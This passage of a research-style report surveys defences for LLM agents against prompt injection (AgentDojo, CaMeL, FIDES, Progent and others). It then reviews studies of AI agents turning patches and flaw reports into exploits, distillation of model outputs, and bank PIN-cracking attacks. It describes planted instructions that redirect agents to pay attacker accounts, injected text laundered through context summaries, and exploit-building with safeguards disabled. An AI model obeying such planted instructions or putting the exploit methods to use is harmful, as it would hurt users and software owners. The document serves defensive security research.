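A provider that cannot tell a thief from an honest customer can still try to restrict the model to the scan. Since 2024, researchers have built AI agents that use capabilities and data labels to enforce this kind of restriction, and have counted how many attacks the agents stop and how many ordinary tasks they still finish. Most of these agents handle email and payments rather than source code, but like a scanner, they have to read text that an attacker may have written.

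### The AgentDojo benchmark

Many of the experiments use the benchmark from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It gives an agent tools and fictional data in four suites: a workspace with email, a calendar and cloud storage; the messaging tool Slack; travel booking; and banking. The first version had 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file. Some needed as many as 18 tool calls.

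Each suite also has injection tasks, which are an attacker's goals for the agent, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark plants instructions for these goals in text an outsider could have written, such as an email or a web page. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same suite gave 629 test cases. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), there are now more than 900.

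After each run, ordinary programs check the simulated world to determine who succeeded. The user succeeds if the right payment has gone out, and the attacker succeeds if money has gone to the attacker's account. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge, because a planted instruction might fool it too.

In the 2024 AgentDojo tests, every model finished fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and adding a second model to detect planted instructions cut the success rate to 8%. Models that finished more tasks tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weak models often fail at the attacker's task too.

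### One task in CaMeL

A detector has to recognise each attack, but developers can also build the system so that a planted instruction cannot trigger a harmful action even if a model obeys it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that follow this principle. In the simplest, the model only picks an action from a fixed list and never sees the result.

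In the dual-model pattern, which the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never reads untrusted data. A quarantined model reads that data but has no tools. An ordinary program stores the quarantined model's answers under names such as VAR1, and the privileged model can pass VAR1 to a tool without reading its contents.

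CaMeL, which Debenedetti and other researchers presented in 2025, extends this pattern by having the privileged model write a whole program before anything reads untrusted data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to send today's schedule to a boss, John Doe. The program might look like this:

```
events = read_calendar(today)
text = quarantined_model("make a list", events)
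send_email(to="john.doe@company.com", body=text)
```

An ordinary software interpreter runs the program line by line. The first line fetches the calendar entries, and the interpreter tags them with their source and permitted readers. CaMeL's developers call these tags "capabilities", although they describe data instead of granting rights. The second line gives the entries to the quarantined model, whose answer inherits their tags.

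Before the third line sends the email, the interpreter checks a policy. Suppose the policy requires that the address came from a trusted source and that its owner may read everything in the message. The address meets the first requirement because it is in the program, which the privileged model wrote from the user's request. If the schedule includes a private medical appointment that John may not see, the check fails, and the system can ask the user whether to send the email anyway.

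Suppose someone has sent the user a calendar invitation containing an instruction to forward the schedule to a stranger. The quarantined model may obey, but it can only write different text. The program has already fixed the tool and the recipient. The attacker can still make the email wrong, for instance by getting the model to leave out a meeting.

This design suits a product with one task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, but a vulnerability scanner's provider knows the task before any customer submits code. Ordinary software could fetch the repository, pass it to a quarantined model and deliver the report. Another of the six patterns gives each document to a separate model, so that an instruction hidden in one file can't affect the analysis of another. A scanner that used this pattern would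 miss flaws that depend on how several files interact.

### Labels in FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES. Its planning model chooses one tool call at a time, as an ordinary agent does, so it doesn't need a complete program in advance. Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label listing who may read it. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read text that draws on both.

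If the planner read anything untrusted, FIDES would treat the whole conversation as untrusted and block most later actions. FIDES therefore gives the planner names in place of untrusted results, as in the dual-model pattern, but shows it trusted results directly.

Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The planner calls the email tool and receives only placeholder names instead of the text. It uses a quarantined model to check whether the emails contain a meeting request, and restricts the answer to "yes" or "no". The planner reads the answer, and if it is "yes", the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another hidden value, which the planner passes to the calendar tool.

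Strictly speaking, the planner has now read one untrusted bit, so this works only under a policy that allows such short answers. A hostile email could still cause an unwanted calendar entry.

Before each tool call, FIDES can check that any action with consequences results from a decision based only on trusted data, and that information goes only to people allowed to read it. In tests with GPT-4o, 152 planted instructions succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its checks turned off, and none with the checks on. Costa and colleagues reached these counts after inspecting every success that the AgentDojo benchmark reported, because it sometimes counted attacks that the policy had blocked.

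### What the checks cost

Costa and colleagues also measured how many ordinary tasks the agents finished when no attack was present. These are their results with o1, a stronger model than GPT-4o, along with the share of tasks in which the right steps depend on data the agent finds while working.

| Suite | Steps depend on data | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
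|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 5.0% | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

On average across the four suites, the ordinary agent without checks finished 84% of the tasks and FIDES with checks finished 61%. With GPT-4o the figures were 84% and 50%. Costa and colleagues call the loss modest, which seems to understate it. Still, hiding data clearly works better than adding the same checks to an ordinary agent. The losses are largest in banking and Slack, where the agent often has to read something untrusted before it knows what to do.

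CaMeL shows the same pattern. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites its developers' report that it solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It also used almost three times as many tokens. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL in 2026 on the banking suite alone, the newer model GPT-5.2 finished 32 of 48 runs without policy checks, and MiMo-v2.5 finished 34. With the checks, each model finished only 18, so a better model does not help much if the policy forbids a step that the task needs.

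Security scores on this benchmark also need careful interpretation, because only 47 of the 144 banking cases test the labels and policies. Garby and colleagues found that in the other 97, the attack could not succeed once the agent had fixed its plan, because it needed a tool or file that the user's task would never call for. Summarizing recent transactions, for example, doesn't involve sending money.

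### An agent harness with a proof

CaMeL has no proof that its label tracking is correct, and Garby and colleagues found faults in it. Besides the implicit flow described earlier, they found that when an untrusted value was inserted into a longer text, CaMeL labelled the result as trusted. Their own system, LLMbda, is a small programming language for writing agents. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. A program can start a side conversation, let a model read untrusted data there and then discard that conversation, so programmers can write the dual-model pattern themselves instead of having it fixed in the system.

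Their noninterference theorem covers every program in the language, including programs that a model writes and runs along the way. It also applies to the interpreter that actually calls the model. The theorem does allow one kind of leak, because a secret may affect whether a run finishes, and a run that breaks a policy stops without finishing. Suppose the run fails to finish with probability d₁ for one secret and d₂ for another. The gap between what an observer would see in the two cases, measured as half the sum of the differences in the probability of each output, is then at most

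(d₁ + d₂) / 2.

If the probabilities are 2% and 4%, the gap is at most 3%. An agent that is often blocked could therefore leak more than one that nearly always finishes its task.

Strict labels would rule out many useful tasks, so LLMbda lets a program endorse untrusted data, which means relabeling it as trusted. Garby and colleagues proved that endorsement can't release secrets, whatever untrusted data an attacker supplies. Endorsement can still let an attacker influence an action, but a program can limit this influence by endorsing only a choice from a short list.

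Their test agent first practises on artificial data, where it can correct its program without reading anything hostile, and then runs the program for real. Using GPT-5.2, it finished 36 of 48 banking runs with its checks on, twice as many as CaMeL finished with checks. Across three models, the attacker succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user asked the agent to make a payment according to a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. Because the agent did what the user had asked, no rule about labels could detect the mistake. Without endorsement, the system blocked this attack, but the agent finished fewer ordinary tasks.

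The banking tools in these tests were simulations written in LLMbda itself. An agent connected to a real bank would also depend on software outside the proof.

### Deriving an agent's rights from its task

Confining an agent to a task requires deciding which rights the task needs. Progent, a 2025 system, gives this decision to a language model, which reads the user's request and writes a list of permitted tools, with limits on how the agent may use them. An ordinary program then checks each tool call against the list. The Progent paper reports that the system cut the success rate of planted instructions in the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%.

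*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, September 2026) proposes a more detailed way to derive an agent's rights. In its example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs, save them as spreadsheets and report the work in a named GitHub repository. The PDFs should determine what goes into the spreadsheets but not which repository receives the report, a distinction that a list of permitted tools can't express.

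The IntentCap system gives each part of an action exactly one permitted source. The user's request supplies the goal and the destination, workflow instructions supply the procedure, the tool's description supplies the form of the call, and results from earlier steps supply only data. A language model combines these into a lease, a short-lived capability for one operation. An ordinary program then checks that each part came from its proper source and that the lease grants no more than the user authorised. If the lease's destination is a repository named only in a PDF, the check fails because the user never named it.

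Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, and IntentCap accepted no unsafe action. When they treated all four sources as equally trusted, the checker accepted 94% of the actions it should have refused. This is good evidence that distinguishing sources by trust matters. But replaying recorded events doesn't show what happens when an attacker responds to the system, and Zheng and colleagues leave adaptive attacks and complete runs to future work.

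*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) addresses the related question of when to make the check. It considers an add-on that lets an agent send email. Two versions of the add-on can have identical code, while the written instructions for one tell the model to include a password. If the evidence looks the same for both versions, a sound reviewer can't remove the later checks for either. Li and colleagues therefore check every call just before it runs, when the recipient, the contents and the user's request are all known.

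Li and colleagues' system traces recorded paths from untrusted or secret data to the proposed action, and separately checks whether the user's request authorises the action's effects. They compared it with other defences on eight benchmarks. It alone had the lowest rate of successful attacks in 62 of 79 comparisons, and it tied for lowest in another 14. Its completion rate on ordinary tasks was at most three percentage points below that of an undefended agent.

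These results are better than those for CaMeL and FIDES on ordinary tasks, but the guarantee doesn't fully apply to the version that produced them. The certified version must keep a dangerous path cut and recheck the final action, whereas the tested version may restore a call that the path check blocked or run a repaired call without rechecking it. The path tracing can also miss a secret that a model has paraphrased or translated.

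### When an agent's history is summarised

When a session grows too long for a model to read at once, many harnesses ask a model to summarise the earlier conversation, then continue from the summary. Fei, Fei and colleagues showed in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (November 2026) that this can undo the protection a system like Progent provides. They recorded 1,108 automatic summaries in Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In every case, the harness presented the summary as a message from the user.

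A system that derives rights from the user's latest message is then deriving them from text that mixes the user's words with documents and planted instructions. In one test, the user had named an account for the rent, and a document the agent read contained a different one. The policy permitted a payment to the document's account in 91% of cases when the researchers derived it from a strong model's summary, and in none when they derived it from the user's own words.

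Deriving the agent's rights once and keeping them would avoid the problem, but the agent could then do little beyond its first task. In sessions with two tasks, an agent with a fixed policy finished the second task in 7 of 60 cases, compared with 41 of 60 when Progent derived a new policy for each request.

Fei and colleagues also proved a limit for any system that judges text without knowing who wrote it. Let p_L be the probability that the system accepts a value from a legitimate record, and p_A the probability that it accepts one from an attacker's record. Then

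p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how well anyone could tell the two kinds of text apart. It is 0 if they are indistinguishable and 1 if they never look the same. If the distance is 0.1 and the system accepts 95% of legitimate records, it must also accept at least 85% of forged ones. As in the two worlds of Sun and colleagues, the system needs evidence from outside the text.

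Here the harness can supply that evidence, because it can identify which messages came from the user. Fei and colleagues had the harness sign each user message on arrival and pass the messages unchanged to the program that sets the policy, while the agent continued to read the summary. If a message is missing or altered, the agent gets no rights. No attack succeeded in 40 test runs, and the design also withstood eight attacks tailored to it. An attacker may still be able to stop the agent's work by triggering that refusal. Signatures don't help when the user leaves a choice to a document, for example by asking the agent to pay whatever account is listed on an invoice.

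### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these results come from attacks that existed before the defence did. Narisetty and colleagues warn that testing against existing attacks once made weaker defences look strong. They describe an earlier study of twelve published defences, mostly detectors, special prompts and extra training. Most had been reported to stop almost all attacks, but attackers who adapted to the defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

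Attackers are also more likely to succeed when they can try repeatedly. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. An attacker who could keep trying would therefore probably get through.

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on three AgentDojo suites using a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and repeated the experiment three times. Planted instructions succeeded against the undefended agent in 25.8% of cases, and Progent reduced this to 4.2%. An attack designed to influence the model that writes Progent's policies succeeded in 2.6% of cases.

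The adaptive attack may simply have been weak, because disguising the instruction to fool the policy model may also have made the agent less likely to follow it. The result therefore does not prove that adaptive attacks fail. The researchers tried only one attack design and used eight user tasks from each suite. On the workspace tasks, no attack succeeded even without a defence, so a third of the comparison cannot show whether the defence helped. In this test, Progent also reduced the share of tasks finished under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

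Other evidence is a little more encouraging. Fei and colleagues report that defences outside the model were the most robust in AutoDojo, an evaluation with adaptive attacks. Li and colleagues ran a small adaptive search against their system, and none of its 30 attempts to obtain an unauthorised effect succeeded. Defences outside the model should also last longer than detectors, because an attacker who has fooled the model still has to achieve the goal through actions that the policy allows, or find an error in the policy.

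Harder tasks may expose such errors. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, that has longer tasks, plans that change as the agent works, and helpful outside instructions that the agent should follow. Narisetty and colleagues note that tests of CaMeL and Progent on AgentDyn revealed problems in assigning policies and a tendency to block legitimate work.

### Where these controls fall short

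All these systems depend on labels and policies that people or models have to write. In the FIDES experiments, Costa and colleagues assigned a policy to each of 27 tools and marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gave them a clear test, but a company has to label its data before it knows where attacks will come from. Narisetty and colleagues add that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted.

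When a system asks the user to approve doubtful actions, the user has to judge whether they are safe. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. A company that reviews hundreds of patches from a scanner could have the same problem.

Tasks whose plan depends on untrusted data are even harder, and Narisetty and colleagues consider them the deepest open problem in this area. A scanner performs this kind of task whenever it uses one file's contents to decide which file to read next. The provider could let the model read any file in a single repository but take no other action. A planted instruction might then make the scan worse, but it couldn't make the model send the code elsewhere.

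Side channels also remain. FIDES guarantees only that protected data doesn't flow directly to the wrong place. Someone who sees which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer something about the data that influenced those choices. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker guarantee because full noninterference would forbid almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two side channels in their own system, one using error messages that an attacker could trigger.

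The biggest gap for a vulnerability scanner is that FIDES and most of the other systems assume the user's messages are trustworthy, because they are designed to protect the user from outsiders. A scanner's provider also has to consider that the customer may be hostile. One of the six design patterns addresses hostile users by deleting the user's prompt before the model writes its answer, but a scanner can't delete the submitted code before analysing it.

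Costa and colleagues also treat answering the user as having no consequences, so FIDES checks policies only before tool calls. If a thief submitted stolen code to a scanner that followed their design, the scanner could report its findings to the thief without failing any check.

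## Experiments on what attackers can build from approved outputs

Someone who steals a scanner's findings or patches still has to turn them into an attack. Several groups of researchers have tested how hard that is by giving AI agents a patch or a short report of a real flaw, then counting how often the agents crashed the vulnerable program or took control of it.

### Patches as a guide to flaws

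Security researchers had for years compared the old and new versions of a program by hand to find the flaw behind a patch. In 2008, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues automated part of this work in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, using patches for five Microsoft programs.

Programmers often fix a flaw by adding a check that rejects dangerous inputs. An input that fails the new check will therefore probably harm the old program. In one example, a program adds two or three to a number to work out how much memory to reserve. The program stores numbers in 32 bits, so the three largest inputs wrap around to almost zero, and it reserves far too little memory. The patch checks that the result is larger than the original number. Brumley and colleagues' software found such checks, turned the conditions for failing them into a formula and solved it for an input. If P is the old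 program, P′ the patched one and φ a rule that classifies what a program does as safe or unsafe, the software looked for an input x such that

φ(P(x)) = unsafe and φ(P′(x)) = safe.

Brumley and colleagues' system usually generated an exploit from a patch within a few minutes. At the time, about a day passed before 80% of the computers using Windows Update had checked for a new patch. The group concluded that people who have received a patch "should be considered armed with an exploit".

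Their definition of an exploit included any input that broke the safety rule, even if it only crashed the program. In *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), the security company Errata Security objected that the researchers had automated one of five steps, usually the quickest. An attacker also has to get the input to the faulty code from outside, turn the fault into control of the machine, and adapt the attack to different versions of the target. Gaining control alone could take several days. Even so, the company expected that somebody would probably have a working exploit for a major flaw within 24 hours of the patch.

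### Anthropic's N-day study

Most attackers used to be slower than that. The WannaCry ransomware struck 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch in 2017, and the security company Mandiant found in a 2020 analysis that 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how far Anthropic's models could shorten the delay.

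The researchers began with 18 security patches for the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. For each patch, the agent received the code changes, the name of the component, the severity rating, and working copies of the program from before and after the fix. They withheld the security advisory, the original reporter's demonstration, and the test that Firefox's maker, Mozilla, wrote for the fix. The agent had a command line and a text editor but no internet access.

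The first task was to crash the unpatched version without crashing the patched one. Six models each had three attempts at every patch. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on two patches, the newer Opus 4.8 on 11, and Mythos Preview on 14. Mythos Preview produced its first crash in about 12 minutes and 13 of the 14 within 40 minutes. It was also the most consistent of three models given 50 attempts at each flaw, succeeding every time on seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on one.

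The models then tried to turn their crashes into exploits. To succeed, an exploit had to read a random secret from a file that JavaScript should not be able to reach. Mythos Preview built eight exploits in roughly 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Opus 4.8 built two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each, and the other two models built none. These exploits worked against the JavaScript component running alone, and an attack on a user of the full browser would usually need further exploits.

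The second test used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel from January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. Each flaw could give an ordinary user full control of the machine. Microsoft doesn't publish Windows source code, so the agent worked from the compiled files, an automatic reconstruction of the code, a list of differences between the versions, and Microsoft's short public advisory. It could test its programs on a virtual machine running the vulnerable version.

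Mythos Preview crashed Windows using 18 of the 21 flaws. This took six hours and cost about $2,200, not counting about two hours spent preparing the reconstructed code. It then built eight complete exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Opus 4.8 caused 15 crashes, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 caused 13 each, but none of them completed an exploit. Opus 4.8 came close, building several of the necessary parts, but failed to combine them.

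Microsoft had rated 14 of these flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview caused crashes with 13 of the 14 and built a full exploit for one rated "Exploitation Unlikely". A company that uses such ratings to decide what to repair first could therefore leave an exploitable flaw until last.

Xiao and colleagues claim more than their results show when they conclude that one person can now turn a month's patches into working exploits in an afternoon. Mythos Preview exploited fewer than half of the flaws in each test, and the times are for the fastest of three attempts. The researchers had also turned off the safeguards on the publicly available models, so those results show what someone could do after getting past the safeguards, not what an ordinary user would get. On the other hand, Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview and would probably do better.

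The Firefox test is most relevant to scanners that return only a patch. The agent had the changed code and almost no explanation, but with a strong model, it could still build exploits. A provider therefore can't assume that a leaked patch is safe because the explanation was withheld. However, most of these results required Mythos Preview, and a scanner's customer doesn't get a Mythos model for writing exploits.

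### What an explanation adds

Linux kernel patches usually come with a message from the developer, so researchers can test how much an explanation helps. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 100 Linux flaws that security researchers had already exploited for rewards from Google. For each flaw, an agent received the patch and its message and had to crash the unpatched kernel, but didn't have to take control of it.

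With GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the agent succeeded on 56 flaws in one run, and on 64 after the researchers repeated the failed cases. An attempt took 19 minutes and cost $4 on average. The success rate was 29% for flaws that depend on the precise timing of several operations, compared with 65% for the rest.

Without the developers' messages, the success rate in a single run fell from 56% to 39%. For the 13 patches whose messages gave no hint of a flaw, removing the message made no difference overall. The drop came from patches whose messages acknowledged a flaw or explained how to trigger it. Most of those messages didn't explain how to trigger the flaw, so even a brief acknowledgement seems to help. A finding typically explains more than these messages did, so it would probably help at least as much.

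An incomplete explanation can also mislead an attacker. In one case, the message and the code change both pointed to one type of object in the kernel's memory. The agents focused on it and failed, because the flaw damaged a different type that neither the message nor the change mentioned.

### From a written report to an attack

A scanner's finding is closer to a vulnerability report than to a patch. *PoCGen* (Simsek, Eghbali and Pradel, 2026) starts from informal vulnerability reports about packages in npm, a public collection of JavaScript software. A language model identifies the type of flaw and the functions that may contain it. An ordinary analysis program then traces how outside data could travel from such a function to a dangerous operation. The model writes an exploit, and another program runs it and checks for a specific harmless effect, such as access to a marked file. Any errors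 go back to the model for another attempt.

Using GPT-5 mini at its lowest reasoning setting, PoCGen exploited 71% of 560 flaws at an average cost of about two cents each. It also succeeded on 76 of 126 reports published since January 2025, after the model's training data ended. A general-purpose agent with the same reports exploited only about 28 of a sample of 100 flaws.

Removing the trace of the data lowered PoCGen's success rate the most, from 71% to 21%. Claude Security's findings may include a diagram of the attack path, which gives a reader similar information. But PoCGen produced its traces from the code itself, so an attacker who has the code and a similar tool would lose little if the provider withheld the diagram.

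Many of these exploits work by calling a package's function directly. A website that uses the package may never pass a visitor's text to that function, so a successful test doesn't mean every such website is open to attack. The exploits also help defenders confirm a flaw and test the fix. Maintainers of GitHub's public security advisory database added five of the exploits to existing reports.

*AXE* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing a finding with fixed fields. Its agents received a web application's source code and the type, file and line numbers of a suspected flaw, but no written description of it. Within five runs, the system exploited 12 of 40 critical flaws. With neither the source code nor the flaw's type and location, it exploited four.

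The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the location, because the agents lost access to the source code at the same time. A thief who submitted stolen code already has that code, so the benefit of the finding alone could be smaller than the measured gain. Sajadi and colleagues also used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer models would probably need less help.

Sajadi and colleagues analyzed 25 cases in which the agent failed. In 15, it misunderstood what the flaw allowed an attacker to do. It attacked the wrong part of the application in 11 and missed a necessary condition, such as logging in first, in 11. Some cases involved more than one mistake. The account of the attack in a longer finding, such as one from Claude Security, might have prevented some of these failures, although the researchers didn't test this.

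### Is finding or exploiting the scarce step?

*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured crashes and exploits separately on 100 tasks from 53 open-source projects. The agents received compiled programs from before and after a fix, but no source code or description. An exploit had to retrieve a secret from a running copy of the vulnerable program. Special access let the researchers test the models with safeguards disabled.

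| Test | Model | Flaws | Crashes | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, Firefox | Mythos Preview | 18 | 14 | 8 |
| Xiao and colleagues, Firefox | Claude Opus 4.8 | 18 | 11 | 2 |
| Xiao and colleagues, Windows | Mythos Preview | 21 | 18 | 8 |
| Xiao and colleagues, Windows | Claude Opus 4.8 | 21 | 15 | 0 |
| Wijayadi and colleagues | GPT-5.6 | 100 | 88 | 20 |
| Wijayadi and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 85 | 6 |
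| Wijayadi and colleagues | Kimi K3 | 100 | 64 | 0 |

The models differed much more in how many exploits they built than in how many crashes they caused. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 caused nearly the same number of crashes, but GPT-5.6 built more than three times as many exploits. It was better at working out what an attacker could do with damaged memory. Sometimes it judged the patched flaw too weak to be useful and found a different one in the old program, so not all of its 20 exploits used the patched flaw.

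Exploiting flaws of this kind is clearly the hard step once somebody knows where to look. This supports the design of products like Claude Security, because a user who receives only findings doesn't get the stronger model's help where its advantage is largest.

These tests provide less evidence about how hard it is to find a flaw, since the agents nearly always had a patched version to compare with the flawed one. However, Wijayadi and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 on 20 tasks without the patched version. It caused 11 crashes and built two exploits, compared with 18 crashes and five exploits when it had both versions. The patch helped, but there were too few exploits to measure the benefit precisely.

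The PoCGen results, however, suggest that a small model can exploit most reported flaws in JavaScript packages for two cents each. If so, a finding gives an attacker most of what they lack when the flaw is this simple. The same report format can therefore be much more dangerous for one kind of software than for another. Withholding the stronger model's help with exploits also protects least against the flaws that are easiest to exploit.

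The owner of a program can make a flaw harder to exploit before repairing it. Wijayadi and colleagues rebuilt the 20 programs that GPT-5.6 had exploited, adding standard protections against memory attacks. The agent could still trigger 15 of the flaws but exploited only two programs. Some of this drop came from chance and technical failures.

### When a finding becomes dangerous

A finding about a flaw in code harms nobody if only the code's owner has it. A company that runs the program on its own servers can fix the flaw and restart the program, which makes the finding useless to anyone who steals it later.

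The danger is greater when many organisations run the same code. Suppose a scanner finds a flaw in an open-source library. The maintainers have to publish the repair so that others can install it, which also lets attackers study it. A legitimate scan thus creates an N-day for everyone who is slow to update. Leaving the flaw alone wouldn't be safer for long, because an attacker with a similar model could find it independently.

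Many updates take much longer than the hours these agents needed. Mozilla's fixes in the Anthropic study were public for a median of 19 days before the release that contained them. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for companies, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a fleet's enrolled devices, and forces a restart only on day 11. Pu and colleagues note that Linux fixes often take dozens of days to reach the versions that people use, and sometimes more than half a year. Medical devices and industrial control systems can take even longer to update, because their operators can't easily interrupt them.

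A stolen finding gives an attacker even more time. The N-day experiments measure time from when a fix becomes available, but an attacker who steals a finding can start work before the code's owner has written a fix. The owner may also not know that anyone else has the code. The experiments therefore probably understate the advantage of an attacker who steals findings soon after a scan.

### Models an attacker can download

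An attacker can use an open-weight model instead of a restricted product for the remaining work. Developers publish these models' weights, so the attacker can run one privately, without account checks, monitoring or a provider's classifiers, and retrain it to stop refusing.

Such models used to be of little help. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an early experiment in which an agent using GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of publicly known flaws, while the open-source models tested exploited none. In the November 2026 tests by Wijayadi and colleagues, the open-weight model Kimi K3 triggered 64 of 100 flaws when given only the compiled programs. It built no exploits, so it could trigger difficult flaws but not exploit them.

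A description of the flaw helped Kimi K3 slightly. On 50 of the tasks, it triggered 35 flaws with descriptions and 32 without, and it completed one exploit. GPT-5.6 did no better with descriptions, and its exploits fell from 12 to 10. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they fit the idea that explanations matter most to less skilled attackers, whether people or models.

A downloadable model is probably already enough to write exploits for simpler flaws. PoCGen needed only GPT-5 mini and still had a high success rate with the older GPT-4o mini. Both are commercial models, but attackers can now download models at least as strong. Keeping exploit writing out of a scanner therefore seems to give little protection for many flaws in JavaScript packages. It gave more protection for the compiled programs that Wijayadi and colleagues tested, though newer open-weight models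 are likely to weaken that protection somewhat.

### Training another model on permitted outputs

Someone who collects enough answers from a strong model can also use them to train a weaker one, which is called distillation. Distillation has many legitimate uses, such as making smaller, cheaper versions of a company's own models. But Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using it to copy Claude's abilities. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also accused operators linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

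In September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made similar accusations in a joint advisory. They said Chinese companies spread their requests over several providers and resellers so that no single provider would see the whole operation. Sun and colleagues studied this situation, in which one party combines answers from identities the provider can't link.

These campaigns collected answers from models with open prompts, and a scanner returns far less varied material. However, teaching a model one skill may take much less data than copying its general abilities. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, tested this in hazardous chemistry. They collected harmless answers from a strong model, trained an open-weight model on them and measured whether it became better at harmful tasks. If W is the open-weight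 model's score before training, F its score afterwards and S the strong model's score, the share of the gap that training closed is

(F − W) / (S − W).

If the open-weight model scores 2 before training and 4 afterwards, and the strong model scores 7, training has closed 40% of the gap. In the main experiment, training on about 5,000 harmless answers closed 39% of the gap between the two models. Training on answers from a newer strong model closed 71% of the same gap. Training on textbooks, or on the open-weight model's own answers, closed much less of it.

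Blocking harmful answers gave some protection. In a direct comparison, training on harmful answers closed 51% of the gap, while training on harmless ones closed 34%. Training on answers from less closely related fields helped much less. A provider could therefore limit the transfer by restricting a narrow range of material, though this would also affect legitimate users who need it.

A vulnerability scanner can't easily restrict material in this way, because findings are its product. Each finding pairs a piece of code with the location of a flaw and an explanation of how to attack it. Such examples are closely related to the task of finding flaws and fairly closely related to exploiting them. A customer could collect many by scanning copies of open-source projects, although this would breach Anthropic's rule on ownership. If a few thousand examples were enough, as they were in chemistry,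 a campaign to collect them could be far smaller than the ones Anthropic described and harder to notice.

These studies did not test whether this would work with findings, or whether short, structured findings would work as well as free text. A line number and a flaw type are still useful training labels because they show a model which code is faulty, but they don't show how to recognise the fault or reason about an attack. The US agencies report that distillation campaigns try to extract models' written reasoning, which suggests that explanations are especially valuable for training. Researchers could measure the difference by training two copies of an open-weight model on the same findings, one with the explanations and one without, and comparing how many flaws each could find and exploit in new code.

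## Older systems that allowed only approved uses of a secret

Banks and statistics offices have long had to let people use a secret without learning it. A bank's computers must check customers' PINs, but the programmers who run them shouldn't be able to read the PINs. A statistics office wants to publish average incomes without revealing anybody's income. Both use interfaces that accept only approved requests, and researchers have been attacking such interfaces for decades.

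### Finding a bank PIN in 15 questions

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant computer that holds cryptographic keys and uses them only to carry out a fixed list of commands. *Cryptographic processors* (Anderson, Bond and colleagues, 2005) traces these devices to military cipher machines and the modules that encrypt PINs for banks.

One command lets a program check a PIN. The program sends the module an account number and an encrypted guess, and the module returns yes or no. There are 10,000 possible four-digit PINs, so a dishonest programmer at the bank would need about 5,000 guesses on average to find the right one. Bond and Zieliński (2003), in *Decimalisation table attacks for PIN cracking*, estimated that the programmer could find about 24 PINs this way in a half-hour lunch break, a risk that banks considered acceptable. They then found a way to reduce the average to 15 guesses.

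Their attack exploited how the module calculates the correct PIN. The module encrypts the account number with a secret key and keeps the first four digits of the result. These digits are hexadecimal, so some may be letters from A to F, which a cash machine's keypad doesn't have. A "decimalisation table" converts them to decimal digits. The usual table leaves 0 to 9 unchanged and turns A to F into 0 to 5, so 3F7C becomes 3572. The designers of many modules didn't treat the table as sensitive and let the calling program supply it.

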